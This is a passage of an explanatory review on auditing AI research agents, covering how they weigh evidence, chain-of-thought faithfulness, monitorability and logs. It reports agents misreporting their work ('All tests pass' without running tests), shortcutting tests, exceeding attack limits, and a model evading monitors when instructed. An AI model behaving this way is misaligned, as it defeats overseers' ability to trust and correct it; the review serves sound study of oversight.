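*rL* / (*rL* + (1 − *r*)*B*), where *L* = *s*ᵏ(1 − *s*)ᵐ⁻ᵏ.

*L* is the probability of the observed sequence if the report is true. *B* is the sequence's average probability if the source is uninformative and every rate is equally likely, which equals *k*!(*m* − *k*)!/(*m* + 1)!. Suppose a source that is 95% reliable reports a 25% chance of heads. If 4 of the next 16 tosses are heads, the chance that the source is right rises to 99%. If 12 are heads, it falls to about 1%. A good reasoner should therefore give a doubtful source less weight from the start and stop trusting even a reliable one when the data clearly contradict it.

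When asked about the next 100 tosses, only one of the six models the researchers ran themselves, Qwen3-32B, both discounted the unreliable source and dropped contradicted reports. Llama 3.1 8B did neither. Qwen3-8B dropped contradicted reports but at first trusted the unreliable source as much as the reliable one, while Gemma-3-12B discounted the unreliable source but didn't drop its report. The three commercial models all gave a reported rate only as much weight as 0.7 to 2.1 tosses.

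Written reasoning did not produce agreement here as it had with the counts. Qwen3.8-27B used only the tosses in 54% of its runs. Qwen3-32B most often calculated the probability that the source was right, doing so in 46% of runs. Qwen3.5-122B combined the reported rate with the tosses according to the source's accuracy in 47% of runs and used only the tosses in 43%. So the same model could resolve the same kind of conflict by different rules in different runs. In research, where a paper's reliability isn't given as a percentage, an agent has even more rules to choose from.

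Evidence can also conflict with a model's default answer, the one it gives when the prompt contains no evidence. In this task, Llama 3.1 8B's default was as hard to move as a belief based on 887 tosses. For the three Qwen models with reported figures, the equivalent was between about 7 and 20 tosses. A default about a coin matters little, but a default about a medical treatment may contain a lot of knowledge from training, some of it correct and some out of date. The default corresponds to *p* in the equation for agents 1 and 2, and an agent's report would rarely mention it.

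### Correct results with wrong explanations

Eulig (2026), in *Position*, studied how agents treat evidence they have produced themselves. He gave a coding agent a simulation of particles passing a light detector embedded in ice and asked whether the arrival times of the light could distinguish muons (heavier relatives of the electron) from electrons. One good measure is the share of photons that arrive within about a nanosecond of the first. This share is higher for muons because part of a muon's path sends a sharp burst of light towards the detector.

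Claude Opus 4.6 carried out 20 runs under four sets of instructions. In four of the runs, its result held up on its own data, but it defended the result with a physical explanation that the same data contradicted. Eulig calls this pattern "Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism".

Three of the four cases came from the five runs with open-ended instructions. In each, the agent calculated the share of photons in the first 20–25% of an event's total duration. At a distance of 10 metres, this share was 92% for electrons and 69% for muons, and the agent concluded that electrons produce a sharper burst of early light. But electron events had about eight times as many photons, so they were more likely to include a few very late ones. The late photons stretched the event's duration, which put most of the others into its first quarter. None of the three agents calculated the share for a fixed window of one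 nanosecond. In the same data, that share was 37% for muons and 17% for electrons, the opposite of what the agents' explanation implied.

The fourth case shows that an agent can respond to evidence at one step and disregard it at another. The instructions falsely stated that electrons have the higher share of early light. All five agents given them rejected the statement because their data contradicted it. One of these agents then chose a different measure, the spread of the arrival times, and explained it by claiming that the muon's path alone spreads the light over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, but its own table gave a total spread of 6.73 nanoseconds for muons at 10 metres.

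Eulig found the same pattern in three of eight further runs with two Gemini 2.5 models. The conference's abstract for *Position* gives four of eight. The difference probably comes from a run that the full paper excludes because its claimed result could not be reproduced from the run's own data.

These numbers show that the failure happens, but not how often. The study used one simulation and models that have since been superseded, and Eulig classified all the runs himself. He also did not test whether the stated explanations match how the agents chose their measures. An agent may have believed the wrong physics from the start, or it may have picked a measure because it gave a good separation and come up with the physics afterwards, and the final report would look the same in either case.

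Even so, a reader can test such an explanation without knowing where it came from. Eulig proposes using the stated mechanism to predict the result in a setting that the agent didn't use to support it, then comparing the prediction with data. This exposed four of the seven faulty explanations. To expose the other three, he recalculated the results with the measure already known to work, which a researcher on a new problem wouldn't have. He designed both checks after he had classified the runs, so their perfect score is weak evidence of how well they would work on new cases. A mechanism that passes may still be wrong, and passing doesn't show how the agent weighed its evidence.

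### How often agents use the evidence they collect

In a much larger study, Ríos-García and colleagues examined agents' written reasoning to see whether the agents weighed evidence. They ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains, including molecular simulation, chemical synthesis design and identifying unknown ions in a simulated laboratory. The agents used three models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B.

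A language model labelled and linked the steps in the text of a sample of these runs. A result counted as ignored if no later step referred to it, and 68% of the sampled runs contained an ignored result. Contrary evidence led the agent to revise a hypothesis in only 26% of runs, and in 71% no belief changed. In 53% of runs, agents made claims they never tested, and in 7% they supported a hypothesis with several independent tests.

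The percentages come from about 620 labelled runs of the 25,000. According to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, the 68% covers runs in which an agent ignored evidence at least once. Longer runs with more results have more chances to be counted. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best performer, ignored evidence in 81% of its runs, compared with 35% for GPT-OSS-120B. Yet Claude revised its hypotheses after contrary evidence most often, in 41% of runs compared with 13%. The rate of ignored evidence was highest, at 82%, in tasks with a well-defined procedure. The best agents came close to full marks on some of these tasks, so some of the unused results may not have mattered.

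The labelling may also have inflated the figure. The labeller was Claude Sonnet 4.5, itself one of the three models under study. It read the runs in short, overlapping sections and was told to leave out any link it was unsure about. Evidence counts as ignored when such a link is missing. Three experts reviewed 25 runs and agreed with 95.7% of the labels. Nearly all their verdicts were "correct", which suggests they were checking labels the model had already assigned. This kind of review finds wrong links more easily than missing ones.

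Other results from the study don't depend on these labels. In the two hardest chemistry domains, an agent had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all of four to six repeated attempts, so a single correct answer was weak evidence that it had a reliable method. Ríos-García and colleagues also gave agents the opening steps of earlier successful runs. This helped with routine procedures, but in the harder domains performance improved only when the agents received nearly the whole solution.

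The version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current agents. But the problem has not obviously gone away. *EurekaBench* (October 2026), a benchmark of scientific discovery, found that agents were good at improving predictions but often relied on untested assumptions, left uncertainty unresolved and stopped without exploring further.

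The labels do not fully support Ríos-García and colleagues' conclusion that the process behind such agents' results can't justify the knowledge they produce, because evidence that is absent from the text may still have influenced the activations. Suppose agent 1 reads experiment C, never mentions it, and reports 80% instead of the 94% it would have reported without C. C would be labelled as ignored. Now suppose agent 2 writes that C used a faulty instrument and leaves it out of the calculation. C would be labelled as used because it is linked to a later judgement, even though it had no effect on the figure.

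## The chain of thought as a record of the inference

Suppose agent 1 writes in its chain of thought, "C had few patients, so it counts for less," and then reports 80%. A reader who takes this sentence as the reason for the figure may be wrong, because the agent may have been heading for 80% before it wrote the sentence, or may have reached the figure without using it.

Unlike a summary written after the answer, a chain of thought has the advantage that it can influence the answer, because the model reads its own text as it writes. Researchers test for this influence by cutting the reasoning short, changing it, or planting a hint in the prompt and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

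### Reasoning that the model has to write down

The best argument for treating the chain of thought as a real record is that a model can do only a limited amount of computation in one forward pass. On a longer task, the intermediate results it writes down are part of the calculation, so a reader can see values that the model used. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called the chance to monitor models in this way "new and fragile", and are among those who have linked the value of such monitoring to how much of the computation has to pass through the text.

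In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) tested whether models have the answer before they write their reasoning. Two Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, solved 200 school arithmetic problems step by step. Garcia cut each solution off after every step and asked for the answer immediately. The table gives the share of these answers that were correct.

| Model | Question only | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | After step 4 | Full reasoning |
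|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 1.5% | 2% | 14% | 27% | 24% | 56% |
| 7 billion | 1.5% | 2% | 8% | 14% | 16% | 49% |

If the models had known the answers from the start and written the steps only to justify them, they would have done much better when stopped early. In a related test, Garcia gave a model longer and longer parts of a correct solution. Its accuracy rose from 2% with the question alone to 77% after four steps and 99% with the whole solution. The last increase is weaker evidence than the earlier ones because these solutions usually end by stating the answer.

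*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) used a task closer to an agent's work. The agent has to move unlocked log files into an archive without touching any locked file. It learns at the start which files are locked. Later it receives messages that a particular file's lock has changed, but not whether the file is now locked or unlocked, so it has to work that out from the history, which stays in its context in full.

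Both tested models can reason first or answer directly, with the same weights. When Qwen3-8B answered directly, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule. When it reasoned first, the rate was between 1.4% and 2.3%. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate fell from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%.

Nearly all of this improvement came from the reasoning that the agent wrote just before each action. In eight-turn episodes, deleting Qwen3-8B's earlier reasoning from the context raised its rate by only half a percentage point. Keeping that reasoning helped more in sixteen-turn episodes, where it lowered the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

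Old notes can also mislead an agent. In one test, Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and a later message announced that it was now locked. When the model then answered directly, it moved the locked file in 31 of 75 cases if it could see its old notes, and in 10 if it could not. An early remark about experiment C may likewise record one step accurately but be a poor guide to the agent's final judgement. The remark may also be gone from the context by then, because the standard settings of both Qwen models remove earlier reasoning at each new turn.

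### Replacing the reasoning

Writing also gives a model more forward passes before it acts, so the improvement doesn't by itself show that the model used what it wrote. To test this, Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved prompts per model and replaced the reasoning with different text. Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 49% of its attempts on these prompts without reasoning, and in 6% with its own reasoning. When a row of dots with the same number of tokens replaced the reasoning, the rate was 47%, so the extra forward passes alone were not enough to produce the improvement.

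Giving the model a correct table of where each file was and whether it was locked lowered the rate only to 32%. The model often moved a file that the table listed as locked. Its own reasoning evidently did more than establish the facts, and probably connected them to the actions the rule allowed.

The researchers then built pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and gave the model the reasoning it had written for the other history. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file when it had the reasoning it had written for that history, but it moved the file in 43 of 114 pairs when the reasoning was swapped. When the reasoning stayed the same and only the history changed, the model's decision to move the file changed in at most two pairs. In this test, the model followed the reasoning it was given almost regardless of whether the history showed the file was locked.

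In 303 pairs where the file's lock had changed once, Qwen3.5-9B moved the locked file 98 times without reasoning and only 7 times with it. This is the study's most striking result, but it is weaker evidence than the size of the drop suggests. The task required moving the file when it was unlocked, and the model did so 13 times without reasoning and 12 times with it. Swapping the reasoning also changed little. The model had become more cautious, but the text did not determine which files it moved.

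Qwen3-8B behaved differently in 122 pairs of the same kind. With reasoning, it moved the locked file 4 times instead of 17, and the unlocked file 37 times instead of 4. Swapping the reasoning nearly reversed these numbers. The test therefore supports reading Qwen3-8B's reasoning as a working record, but gives little support for reading the other model's reasoning that way.

### What notes cannot carry

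Some intermediate results are hard to write down in a usable form. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, asked 205 models to count identical items in a row. The typical model was reliable up to about 50 items, and the best up to 627. In 77 comparisons of the same model with and without reasoning, the median change in this limit was zero, although reasoning typically used 224 times as many tokens.

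Three models that Dai and Fan tested on other tasks could follow chains of references several times longer than the sequences they could count. Dai and Fan attribute the difference to whether a model's notes can identify a place in the input. A model following a chain can write down which link it has reached and find that link again. If it writes "37 so far" while counting a row of identical items, nothing in the row marks where the 37th item is.

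They suggest that drawing a hypothesis from every result of a long project is similar to counting, because every result contributes to the answer but no single result contains it. This is tentative, and they do not claim that a model that counts badly will also be a bad researcher. An agent can write a note about each of a few named experiments, but an impression it forms from hundreds of similar measurements would be much harder to find in its notes.

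### Answers that come before the reasoning

Cutting the reasoning short can also show that a model needed very little of it. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) stopped several models after every sentence of their reasoning and made them answer. Qwen3-4B's answer changed at some point in only 32% of queries. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average.

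The result depends heavily on the task. The table shows how often the answer stayed the same from before the first sentence of the chain of thought to the end, ignoring brief changes that soon reversed.

| Task | Qwen3-4B | GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 99% | 96% |
| Writing a search query | 63% | 97% |
| Multiple-choice question | 67% | 64% |
| Numerical problem | 24% | 15% |

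The overall figure of 32% depends on the mix of tasks, which included 1,000 tool choices but only 500 numerical problems. Tool choices matter for research agents because an agent makes one at nearly every step. If the agent would have chosen the same tool without reasoning, the reasons it wrote did not produce the choice.

Even so, the model may have used the paragraph to check its answer, and might have changed the answer if the check had failed. The test also records only which answer the model gives, not how probable that answer was, so reasoning could raise the probability from 55% to 95% without registering as a change. Datta and colleagues trained a simple detector to stop the reasoning once the answer seemed stable. This cut about 500 tokens per query and reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points, so the later text still mattered in a few cases.

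A 2025 study from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, reported in Quanta Magazine, also found that 30–60% of the reasoning steps in leading open models had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions. Researchers on both sides of the debate told the magazine that negative findings, especially from smaller open models, may not apply to the newest commercial models. The positive findings from Qwen models may not apply to them either.

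### How the last line can mislead

A researcher can also change one step of the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In the treatment example, they could replace "C had few patients" with "C had many patients" and ask for the figure again. If the figure stays at 80%, the remark about C apparently had no effect.

Garcia found a serious problem with this method. When he introduced errors into the last third of correct arithmetic solutions, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy fell from 97% to 21%, while errors in the first or middle third did not lower it. The drop depended mostly on the final line of the solutions, which stated the answer, rather than on the reasoning near the end. After Garcia removed that line, errors in the last third lowered accuracy by only 4 percentage points.

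He then combined correct and faulty reasoning with correct and wrong final lines. The same model gave the right answer in these shares of cases:

| | Correct final line | Wrong final line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Faulty reasoning | 95% | 2% |

The model mostly copied the last line of the reasoning, although it could often work the answer out from the steps when there was no final line to copy. The line's position also mattered. A 7-billion-parameter model followed a wrong answer 59% of the time when it came at the end of the reasoning, but 2% of the time when it came in a header before the question.

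In the treatment example, the chain of thought may end with "so about 80%". If someone edits the remark about C but leaves that ending in place, the model may copy 80% into its report. The remark would then seem irrelevant, even if it had originally helped the model arrive at 80%.

This effect shrinks in larger models. When correct reasoning ended in a wrong final line, Qwen 2.5-7B followed that line every time in one version of the test, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 did so in 30% of cases, and Qwen 2.5-32B in 1%. Size isn't the only factor, since Qwen3-14B, which is about as large as Phi-4, followed it in 48%. Garcia recommends that researchers check whether the model needs the reasoning at all, note where the reasoning states the answer, and test changes to every part of it.

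His finding also affects how to read the file-moving experiments. Swapping the whole text redirected the agent, but when Mouseli and Moayedi changed only the statements about locks in the agent's own reasoning, its move changed in only one pair. They conclude that the action followed the text's conclusions and plan, but the experiment doesn't show whether the written facts led to that plan.

### Planted hints

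A hint test looks for influences that the reasoning leaves out. A researcher asks a model a set of questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that favours one option. If the model chooses that option more often with the hint, the hint influenced its answers, and faithful reasoning should mention it.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues used worked examples in the prompt to bias models towards certain answers, and found that the models' explanations did not always match what had influenced them. Those models reasoned in writing because they were prompted to. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that models trained to reason do not always state their actual reasoning either. According to a review by Wang (2026), *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, some studies that give models hints suggest that reasoning models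 mention influential hints more often than other models, but still far from always.

A hint test can prove that an explanation is incomplete, but it covers only the influence the researcher planted. It doesn't show that the rest of the reasoning is false. It works best across many questions, because the model might have given any single answer that agrees with the hint without the hint.

Following a hint takes very little calculation. If a user tells the agent "we're all hoping this treatment works", that remark could raise the agent's estimate from 70% to 80% within a forward pass, without the model having to write anything about it. The argument about long calculations therefore doesn't apply to the influences that hint tests examine.

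### Three explanations of why reasoning helps

Models often do better when they reason in writing, but researchers disagree about why. Wang compares three hypotheses, each of which implies that an experimenter would have to change something different to change the answer.

| Hypothesis | What mainly carries the reasoning | What should change the answer most |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | The sequence of internal states in the network | A change to those states, even if the text stays the same |
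| H2 | The written chain of thought | A change to the meaning of the text |
| H0 | Extra computation in any form | More or less computation, whatever the text says |

The best evidence for H2 comes from systems that force the answer to depend on the written steps, for example by passing them to a program that calculates the result. Experiments in which models did better with meaningless filler tokens support H0, as do methods that improve answers by sampling or searching more. For H1, Wang cites studies in which researchers read a correct answer from a model's internal states before it appeared in the text, and others in which they improved the model's reasoning by changing those states directly.

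Wang concludes that H1 is the best default, though it doesn't fit every task. H2 can be more accurate when a task forces the model to write out its steps or use an inspectable plan, and H0 can be more accurate when success depends mainly on search. Much of the evidence can't separate the three, because asking a model to reason changes its text, its internal states and how much computation it does together.

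The test with dots in the file-moving task comes closer to separating them. The dots took up as many tokens as the reasoning but did not help, which is evidence against H0 for that task. Mouseli and Moayedi note that this shows the content matters but does not show that the two conditions involve equal computation. A 2024 New York University study found that dots could work in place of readable reasoning, so the result evidently varies with the task and the model's training.

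Wang mainly asks what researchers should study by default, but someone auditing a single report has a narrower problem. Even if most of a model's reasoning happens in its internal states, the chain of thought may still contain the step the auditor needs to check.

### When both sets of results hold

Asking whether the model could have done each step without writing resolves most of the conflict. Qwen3-4B almost never changed its choice of tool while it reasoned, but it changed its answer to about three quarters of the numerical problems. The same model can therefore use one step to explain a choice it has already made and the next to do work that it needs to write out.

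A single research run would contain both kinds of step. An agent can probably choose which database to search without writing anything first, so its stated reasons for the choice deserve little weight. If it has to exclude patients one by one from a long list and recalculate a rate, it is more likely to depend on its written figures. In the coin study, for example, when Qwen3.8-27B wrote down a miscount, its answer nearly always followed from it.

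The judgement about experiments A, B and C is a harder case. The comparison is small enough for a single forward pass, so the agent could have made it before writing the remark about C. It could also have worked out the odds in writing, with the remark as part of the calculation. An auditor can't tell which happened from the wording alone. Brief judgements like this one are often what readers of a report most want explained.

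Reasoning can also be only partly faithful. An agent might write out a calculation and use every number in it, but never mention that a user's hopeful remark led it to choose a favourable starting estimate. Truncating or replacing the calculation might confirm that the answer depended on it, while a hint test would reveal the omission.

### Astra's monitorability

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the test results behind the company's admission that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests measure monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can tell from a model's reasoning what the model did or what influenced it.

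In the ordinary tests, nobody encouraged Astra to hide anything. Astra carried out a task, and GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the monitor, answered a question about it. Depending on the test, the question was whether a planted change had influenced Astra's answer, which steps Astra had taken, or whether its work had a certain property, such as cheating on a coding task. OpenAI compared the monitor's answers with known facts and scored it on both detecting what had happened and avoiding false alarms.

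When the monitor read only the chain of thought, it did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most reasoning lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less. Astra's reasoning often left out the evidence the monitor needed, and was empty or nearly empty more often than its predecessor's. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote more.

The gap remained in two sets of tasks, one of them health questions that included the patient's own opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification. This resembles the older hint results, except that Astra's final answers acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than its predecessor's did. On these questions, a monitor that saw only Astra's actions and answers did better than it had with GPT-5.6 Sol. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model's private reasoning always discloses more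 than its report does.

Some of the differences came from wording or from the monitor's mistakes. On coding tasks with no legitimate solution, Astra tended to describe a workaround as normal code restructuring, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described it as a way around the restriction. OpenAI does not think this was necessarily deliberate concealment.

A consideration can also appear in the reasoning without determining what the agent does. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity tasks with limits on which systems it could attack. In a selected group of runs that were especially likely to go wrong, Astra always considered those limits in its reasoning but often went beyond them. A reader who found only the passage about the limits might have expected Astra to stay within them.

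OpenAI also switched off Astra's written reasoning and found that the model could still do far more than earlier models could without it. Results from the AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. Earlier parts of the system's reasoning may therefore disappear from the record because the model no longer has to write them down.

In the adversarial tests, OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection or to control the form of its reasoning. Astra was better at both than its predecessor, and it sometimes evaded the monitors. These tests measure what the model can do when instructed, not how often it hides anything in normal use. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide the reasoning a hard task requires inside unrelated text. If that is right, some of the reasoning on hard tasks must still be visible. *GPT-6 Astra the system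 card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on LessWrong, calls the company's claim unjustified.

OpenAI's system card reports a decline in ordinary tests as well as adversarial ones. Its shorter safety overview describes the findings as "largely based on adversarial evaluations", which could give the impression that the decline appears only when someone provokes it. The ordinary results matter more to someone auditing a research report, because an agent that isn't trying to hide anything can still leave too little text to explain its conclusion.

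### Hidden and summarised reasoning

All of this assumes the auditor has the text the model wrote. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI has not published raw chains of thought from its reasoning models since 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic follow the same policy, so outsiders may get a summary or only the answer.

In May 2026, one of OpenAI's models solved the unit distance problem, a well-known question in geometry. What followed shows how easily people can confuse a chain of thought with a summary of it. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine, "We have released the chain of thought," but the company had released a "rewritten summary", which two human experts had produced with the help of Codex, another OpenAI model. Mathematicians can check the proof without the original text, but a historian who wanted to know which ideas the model tried first, and why it gave them up, would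 have to rely on what the experts chose to include.

The tests described above work poorly with a summary. To cut the reasoning short or change a step, a researcher has to feed the original text back into the model, and a paraphrase may lead it to a different answer. Hint tests are still possible, but if the summary doesn't mention the hint, the researcher can't tell whether the model left it out of its reasoning or the summarizer did. A summary could also omit a brief remark about experiment C, or make a hesitant chain of thought look more orderly than it was.

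Developers sometimes give outside evaluators more access. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had a near-final version of Astra for three days and could see its chain of thought on two of those days. It had no such access to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it used figures for the older GPT-5.5 as the baseline for how often the models wrote about being tested. OpenAI could make the more direct comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, but outsiders can't repeat it without the raw text.

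Researchers who run open-weight models can save every token and repeat any of these tests, which is why so much of the independent evidence comes from small Qwen models. An auditor of a commercial agent's report should at least find out whether the "reasoning" in the file is the model's own text, a summary by another model, or an account that people edited afterwards.

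## What execution logs and final reports can prove

An execution log remains useful when a company hides its model's chain of thought, because the surrounding software writes the log. The log can show that an agent ran an analysis, and with what settings, even if the agent never mentioned it. It is much weaker evidence of the agent's reasons. A final report usually gives reasons, but the agent writes it, so even its factual claims need checking against the log and the agent's files.

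### What a log entry establishes

Suppose the agent in the treatment example used a script to analyse experiment C. The log entry might contain the following.

| Field | Entry | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:06:31 to 14:06:40 | When the analysis ran, and which results the agent had already obtained |
| Tool | Python | The agent ran a program and did not simply estimate the answer |
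| Input | Analyse C, exclude patients over 70 | The analysis left out the older patients |
| Result | No benefit, 31 patients | What the scaffold returned to the model |

If the log is accurate, this entry proves that the agent made the call, what it sent and what it got back. It doesn't prove that the script was correct or that the result influenced the conclusion.

The order of the entries can also show which results the agent had seen before it made a choice. If the agent had run the same script on all patients at 14:02, it had already seen that result when it excluded the older ones. An auditor would then want to know whether the agent had planned the exclusion before seeing the result.

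The meaning of a log entry depends on how the run was set up. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) advises analysts to find out what the task, model settings, scaffold, available tools and prompts were. For example, an agent that never checked its result may have had no tool for doing so, or reached its token limit first.

### Who writes the log

A log is independent evidence only if the agent can't alter it. Some systems have the agent record its own steps, and that record can be wrong about simple facts. In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Neelmani Vispute and Aditya Kadam of Oracle mention an agent that reported searching in the Montreal region when its tool call had specified Ashburn.

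To catch errors in an agent's account of its actions, Vispute and Kadam propose three recorders outside the agent's control. One sits between the agent and its tools and copies every request and response. Another records each shell command before it runs, and the third records which files appear, change or disappear. The agent can read these logs but not modify them. After the run, a script compares the logs with the agent's account, looks for calls that appear in only one of them or in both with different inputs, and calculates a score between 0 and 1. A low score means that the account is unreliable. Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that a high score does not show that the agent's stated reasons are true.

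Tampering is also a practical concern. Investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face found falsified records, so an auditor needs to know which program wrote each log entry and whether the agent had permission to change it.

### The same call for different reasons

Even an accurate log may fit several explanations of what the agent was trying to do. Vispute and Kadam illustrate this with an agent that investigates why users can't connect to a database. In run A, it checks the listener, the program that accepts connections, because it plans to check every layer of the system in turn. In run B, it checks the listener because it noticed the letters "TNS" in an error message. Both runs make the same call and get the same answer, and according to Vispute and Kadam they also leave the same saved state.

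They define the state after step *k* as *S*ₖ = (*M*ₖ, *C*ₖ, *T*ₖ), where *M*ₖ is the message history, *C*ₖ is a set of values the agent software keeps, and *T*ₖ is the record of tool calls. They want to recover *R*ₖ = (*I*ₖ, *O*ₖ, *N*ₖ, *P*ₖ), where *I*ₖ is why the agent acted, *O*ₖ is what it concluded from the result, *N*ₖ is how that conclusion changed its strategy, and *P*ₖ is the version of the plan it was following. They call *R* non-identifiable because the same *S* is compatible with more than one *R*, much as a report of 80% is compatible with many ways of weighing A, B and C.

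The example is weaker than it appears because the message history *M*ₖ contains the text the model wrote, and Vispute and Kadam assume that the full text of every response is available. The states in runs A and B are identical only if the agent wrote exactly the same words in both. If it wrote "I'll check each layer in turn" in run A and "the error mentions TNS" in run B, the states are different, and a reader could tell the runs apart.

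If the same model read the same text in both runs, its activations would also be the same, apart from small numerical differences, so it is hard to see how its purpose could differ between them. For the purposes to differ, something must be missing from the saved state, such as a chain of thought that the provider withholds, or the runs must have used different models.

Saved states often lack the information needed to tell why an agent took an action, and ordinary logs can have the same gap. For example, an agent analyzing a treatment trial might exclude patients over 70 to follow the trial's protocol or to get a better result. The command is the same in both cases, so if the log contains only the command, an auditor can't tell which reason applied.

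When the full text is available, the remaining argument is that an agent's reasons are hard to reconstruct in a standard format, not that they can't be recovered at all. Software that extracts purposes from free text will make mistakes, and the wording varies too much between runs for easy comparison. This matters to Vispute and Kadam because they want to measure, for example, how often an agent changes its plan after the first step, across hundreds of investigations a day. They propose that the agent record its intentions in fixed fields as it works, though they accept that these entries may be rationalisations.

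### What logs add to a result

Many questions about an agent's conduct don't depend on its intentions. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) uses "agent log mining" to mean analysing execution records to find abnormal behaviour, diagnose failures and assess how an agent worked. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that this should be routine. They use "log" broadly, to include the agent's instructions, its written reasoning and the grading of its answer.

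Agents can get the same score in very different ways. An agent that fixes a bug may have understood the problem, or it may have copied the fix from a later version of the code. Some agents in cybersecurity tests found the answers in blog posts. Other agents were supposed to reproduce a figure by running scripts, but read the answer from a text file instead. An auditor can settle each of these cases by checking which pages or files the agent opened.

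Kirgis and colleagues also used logs to check a test of customer service agents for an airline, in which another language model plays the customer. The test measures how often an agent would succeed in all five attempts at a task. They first looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed, then used language models to find possible faults and checked these by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. Nine conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions and eight had database or grading errors. Without the faulty tasks, the average score of 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Dropping any group of tasks that agents usually fail would raise the average, so the finding depends on whether the manual check identified faulty tasks correctly.

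The logs also showed that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to let a customer persuade it to break the airline's policy, even though the two models had similar scores.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that better tests would not make logs unnecessary, because test designers can't foresee every shortcut an agent may find. A more serious difficulty is that long logs often need a language model to read them, and that model can make mistakes. The researchers argue that spotting one kind of behaviour in a transcript is easier than carrying out the whole task, and they recommend checking the model's labels against human judgements on logs that weren't used to write the criteria.

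They also write that only logs reveal "how and why" an agent got its result. Their examples support the "how" better than the "why". A log can show that the agent opened a file, but evidence of why usually comes from the written reasoning in the log, which may not be faithful. In one of their examples, OpenAI's o3 considered giving wrong answers on purpose and then answered honestly. Without the reasoning text, its log would have looked like that of a model that never considered doing so.

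### What agents leave out of their reports

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) measures how much of an agent's work its closing message covers. The study used 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects, with 355,942 tool calls in total. A language model split each closing message into claims. Text-matching rules and the model then linked each claim to at most one action in the log.

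In the 5,115 sessions with enough data, the reports referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions on average. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report made four claims. Each claim could match only one action, so four claims could cover at most 7% of the 59 actions. Even a sentence like "I updated all twelve test files" would count as one action. The 9.4% average therefore mainly reflects how short the reports are and doesn't measure whether they omit anything important.

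For a second measure, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave a language model only the report and had it list the actions the report implied, using six broad types such as reading, writing and running commands. They compared the number of actions of each type with the number in the log using an F1 score, which combines the share of listed actions that are correct with the share of real actions that were listed. The average score was 0.20, so they conclude that a reader could recover about a fifth of the log.

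The test included no human readers, and the model didn't have to identify which files the agent had read or in what order. A short list of actions also scores low against a long log, even if every action is correct. Four correct actions against a log of 59 would score 2 × 4/(4 + 59), or 0.13. The actual median was 0.14.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that when an agent departed from its stated plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more than the log. They took the share of the report's action types that appear in the same order in the plan and subtracted the share that appear in the same order in the log. This difference rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55.

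Part of this correlation follows from the definitions. If the log contains every planned step in the planned order, any sequence that the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so the difference can't be positive, however the agent writes its report. Reports may still drift towards abandoned plans, but the correlation is weaker evidence of this than it appears.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims were false, but the measure failed their own check. They judged 99 claims by hand and agreed with the language model on only 56% of them. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.185, where 1 is perfect agreement. The model labeled 67% of the claims as supported by the log, while they labeled only 36% as supported. They therefore draw no conclusion from the model's estimate that 35% of all claims were unsupported.

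In the hand-checked cases, one agent reported "All tests pass" after it had only searched the text of the test files. Another claimed to have pushed its changes to a shared server, but its log contained no push command. A complete log is strong evidence against claims like these. It is less useful for checking a claim like "the bug is fixed", because no single action makes that true.

All the sessions involved coding, and 83% used the same scaffold, Claude Code, so reports on scientific experiments may omit a larger or smaller share of actions. In the paper's results section, the share of actions that reports mentioned was slightly lower, by about 1.6 percentage points, when the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. According to the abstract, however, omission did not depend on whether a person later had to correct the work.

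### Papers that do not match the work

A research paper gives an agent far more room to describe its work than a closing message does. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked nine agents to write follow-up papers on 15 open problems in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and chemistry. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed the problems from their own work and set the conditions a good paper would have to meet. Each agent had to submit a paper, its code and its logs.

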